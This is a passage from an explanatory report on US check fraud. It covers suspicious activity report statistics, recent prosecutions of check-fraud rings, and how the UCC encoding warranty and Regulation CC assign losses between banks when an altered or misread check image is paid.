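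The $688 million includes attempts as well as losses. American Banker's *FinCEN analyzed 15,000 check fraud cases* notes that many reports gave the full amount of a check even though no transaction had taken place. The gap between the amount attempted and the amount lost can be large. In a Minnesota case, prosecutors allege that a group deposited or tried to deposit more than $5.1 million in stolen business checks and obtained more than $1.5 million, according to FOX 9's *$5.1M in business checks stolen in Twin Cities fraud scheme, feds say*.

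*2025 SAR Data Across Payment Systems* (Witchey, 2026) reports that banks and other firms filed 475,878 suspicious activity reports involving checks in 2025, 8.7 percent fewer than in 2024. It gives identical totals for two other kinds of payment, probably because of a copying error, so the check figure may be wrong too. If it is right, there was about one report for every 19,000 checks, based on the 9.2 billion that cleared in 2024. However, one report can cover many checks, and banks don't notice every fraud.

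Federal Reserve Financial Services (2026) surveyed more than 400 institutions in late 2025 and found that fraud was rising across payment types. Sixty-three percent of the institutions had seen attempted check fraud in the previous 12 months. Counterfeit checks had increased at 32 percent of them, check washing at 21 percent and payee forgery at 18 percent. The margin of error is 6 percentage points, so counterfeiting probably did increase at more institutions than the other two, but the order of those two is uncertain.

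Recent prosecutions show how criminals turn such checks into cash. In July 2026, federal prosecutors in Florida announced 19 guilty pleas in a conspiracy that cheated about 26 banks and more than 200 victims, including law firms, school districts and state agencies. According to the Justice Department's *Nineteen Individuals Plead Guilty to Statewide Bank Fraud Conspiracy*, the group stole checks and used check-writing software to alter them and create fictitious ones. It looked up businesses' account balances and check numbers, then recruited people who handed over their own bank logins and debit cards.

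*A check-fraud ring's playbook, and how banks caught on* (Pape, 2026) describes a Florida ring, apparently the same one, that drilled its recruits to avoid bank alerts. Another group allegedly stole $7 million from nine banks and credit unions, and the indictment quotes text messages that helped get deposits past their fraud controls (Pape, 2026, *Check fraud ring stole $7M from nine banks, credit unions*). These groups put their effort into the later steps, where a recruit with an ordinary account history is probably more useful than a technically perfect image.

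Speed also matters. In a Rochester, New York, case, a man who had conspired to obtain hundreds of stolen checks used social media to recruit people to deposit them and withdraw the money before the issuing bank detected the fraud. The Justice Department announced that he would serve 18 months in prison. American Banker's *Georgia woman sentenced for $1.5 million bank fraud scheme* describes a woman who set up a shell company and deposited stolen, altered business checks by phone. Fabricated checks can be for much larger amounts. FOX 26 Houston's *5 Houston-area residents charged in $1M tax refund scheme* reports that prosecutors charged five people over a counterfeit US Treasury refund check for $1,052,615.97.

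The public accounts of these cases describe theft, alteration, counterfeiting and impersonation. None mentions an image that someone altered to make software misread an amount. This fits the view that criminals prefer easier methods, but it is weak evidence that misreading attacks never happen. A bank that found $701 booked for a legible $401 check would probably treat it as a software error and correct it, without looking for altered pixels or telling the police.

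### Who bears the loss

US law treats a misread amount differently from an altered or counterfeit check. Most of the rules come from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with small variations, and from Regulation CC, the Federal Reserve's rule on check collection.

When the bank of deposit sends the amount as a number, it makes an *encoding warranty*. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-209*, anyone who encodes information on a check after its issue warrants to later banks that the information "is correctly encoded". The section makes no exception for a deceived bank. If a business encodes its own checks before depositing them, its bank makes the warranty too. Regulation CC has a similar warranty, and its official commentary, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Sec. 229.34*, applies it to electronic checks.

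If a misreading attack causes the paying bank to take $701 from a customer who ordered a payment of only $401, the bank should return $300 to the customer. It can then claim that $300 from the bank of deposit. The same section of the Iowa code also allows a bank that acted in good faith to recover its expenses and lost interest. The bank of deposit can try to recover the money from the depositor, who may have emptied the account. If one bank holds both accounts, it has no other bank to claim from.

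A court might instead treat the changed pixels as an alteration. The Federal Reserve defines an altered check as one with unauthorized changes, such as to the payee or amount, that modify someone's obligation. The image still shows an obligation to pay $401, so an encoding error seems the better description. The choice may not matter much here, because the bank of deposit usually bears the loss from an altered check too.

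*Scam Likely*, a guide from the law firm Miller Nash, explains that the law places the loss on the bank in the best position to catch the fraud. The bank of deposit should notice scribbled changes when it takes the check. The paying bank should recognize its customer's signature and check design, so it usually bears the loss from a counterfeit. These expectations made more sense when bank employees handled paper checks instead of black-and-white images.

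Banks often can't tell an altered check from a counterfeit once the paper is gone. If banks disagree over whether a substitute or electronic check was altered or counterfeited, and the original is not available for inspection, the Federal Reserve Board's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks* (2018) presumes that it was altered. This presumption shifts the loss toward the bank of deposit. The original of a digitally altered check would settle the question because it still shows $401, but the fraudster has it and has no reason to produce it.

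The 2017 amendments to Regulation CC have separate rules for check images that were generated on a computer and never had a paper original. A bank that passes on such an image must generally compensate later banks for losses that arise because the item never existed on paper or because the account holder didn't authorize it. The loss would then move back to the bank of deposit, although the paying bank would usually bear the loss if the same forgery were printed on paper.

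Someone who deposits an image of a check keeps the paper and can try to deposit it at a second bank. Under the 2017 amendments to Regulation CC, the bank that accepted the image must cover the second bank's loss if the paper check comes back unpaid, according to Miller Nash's *Reg CC Goes Paperless*. The second bank loses this protection if it accepted a check whose endorsement conflicted with the way the customer deposited it. K&L Gates' *Regulation CC Amendments Reallocate Risks of Remote Deposit* (2017) gives the Federal Reserve's example of such an endorsement, "for mobile deposit only". A bank can therefore avoid paying for some second deposits by requiring those words on the back of every check it receives by phone and confirming that they appear in the image.
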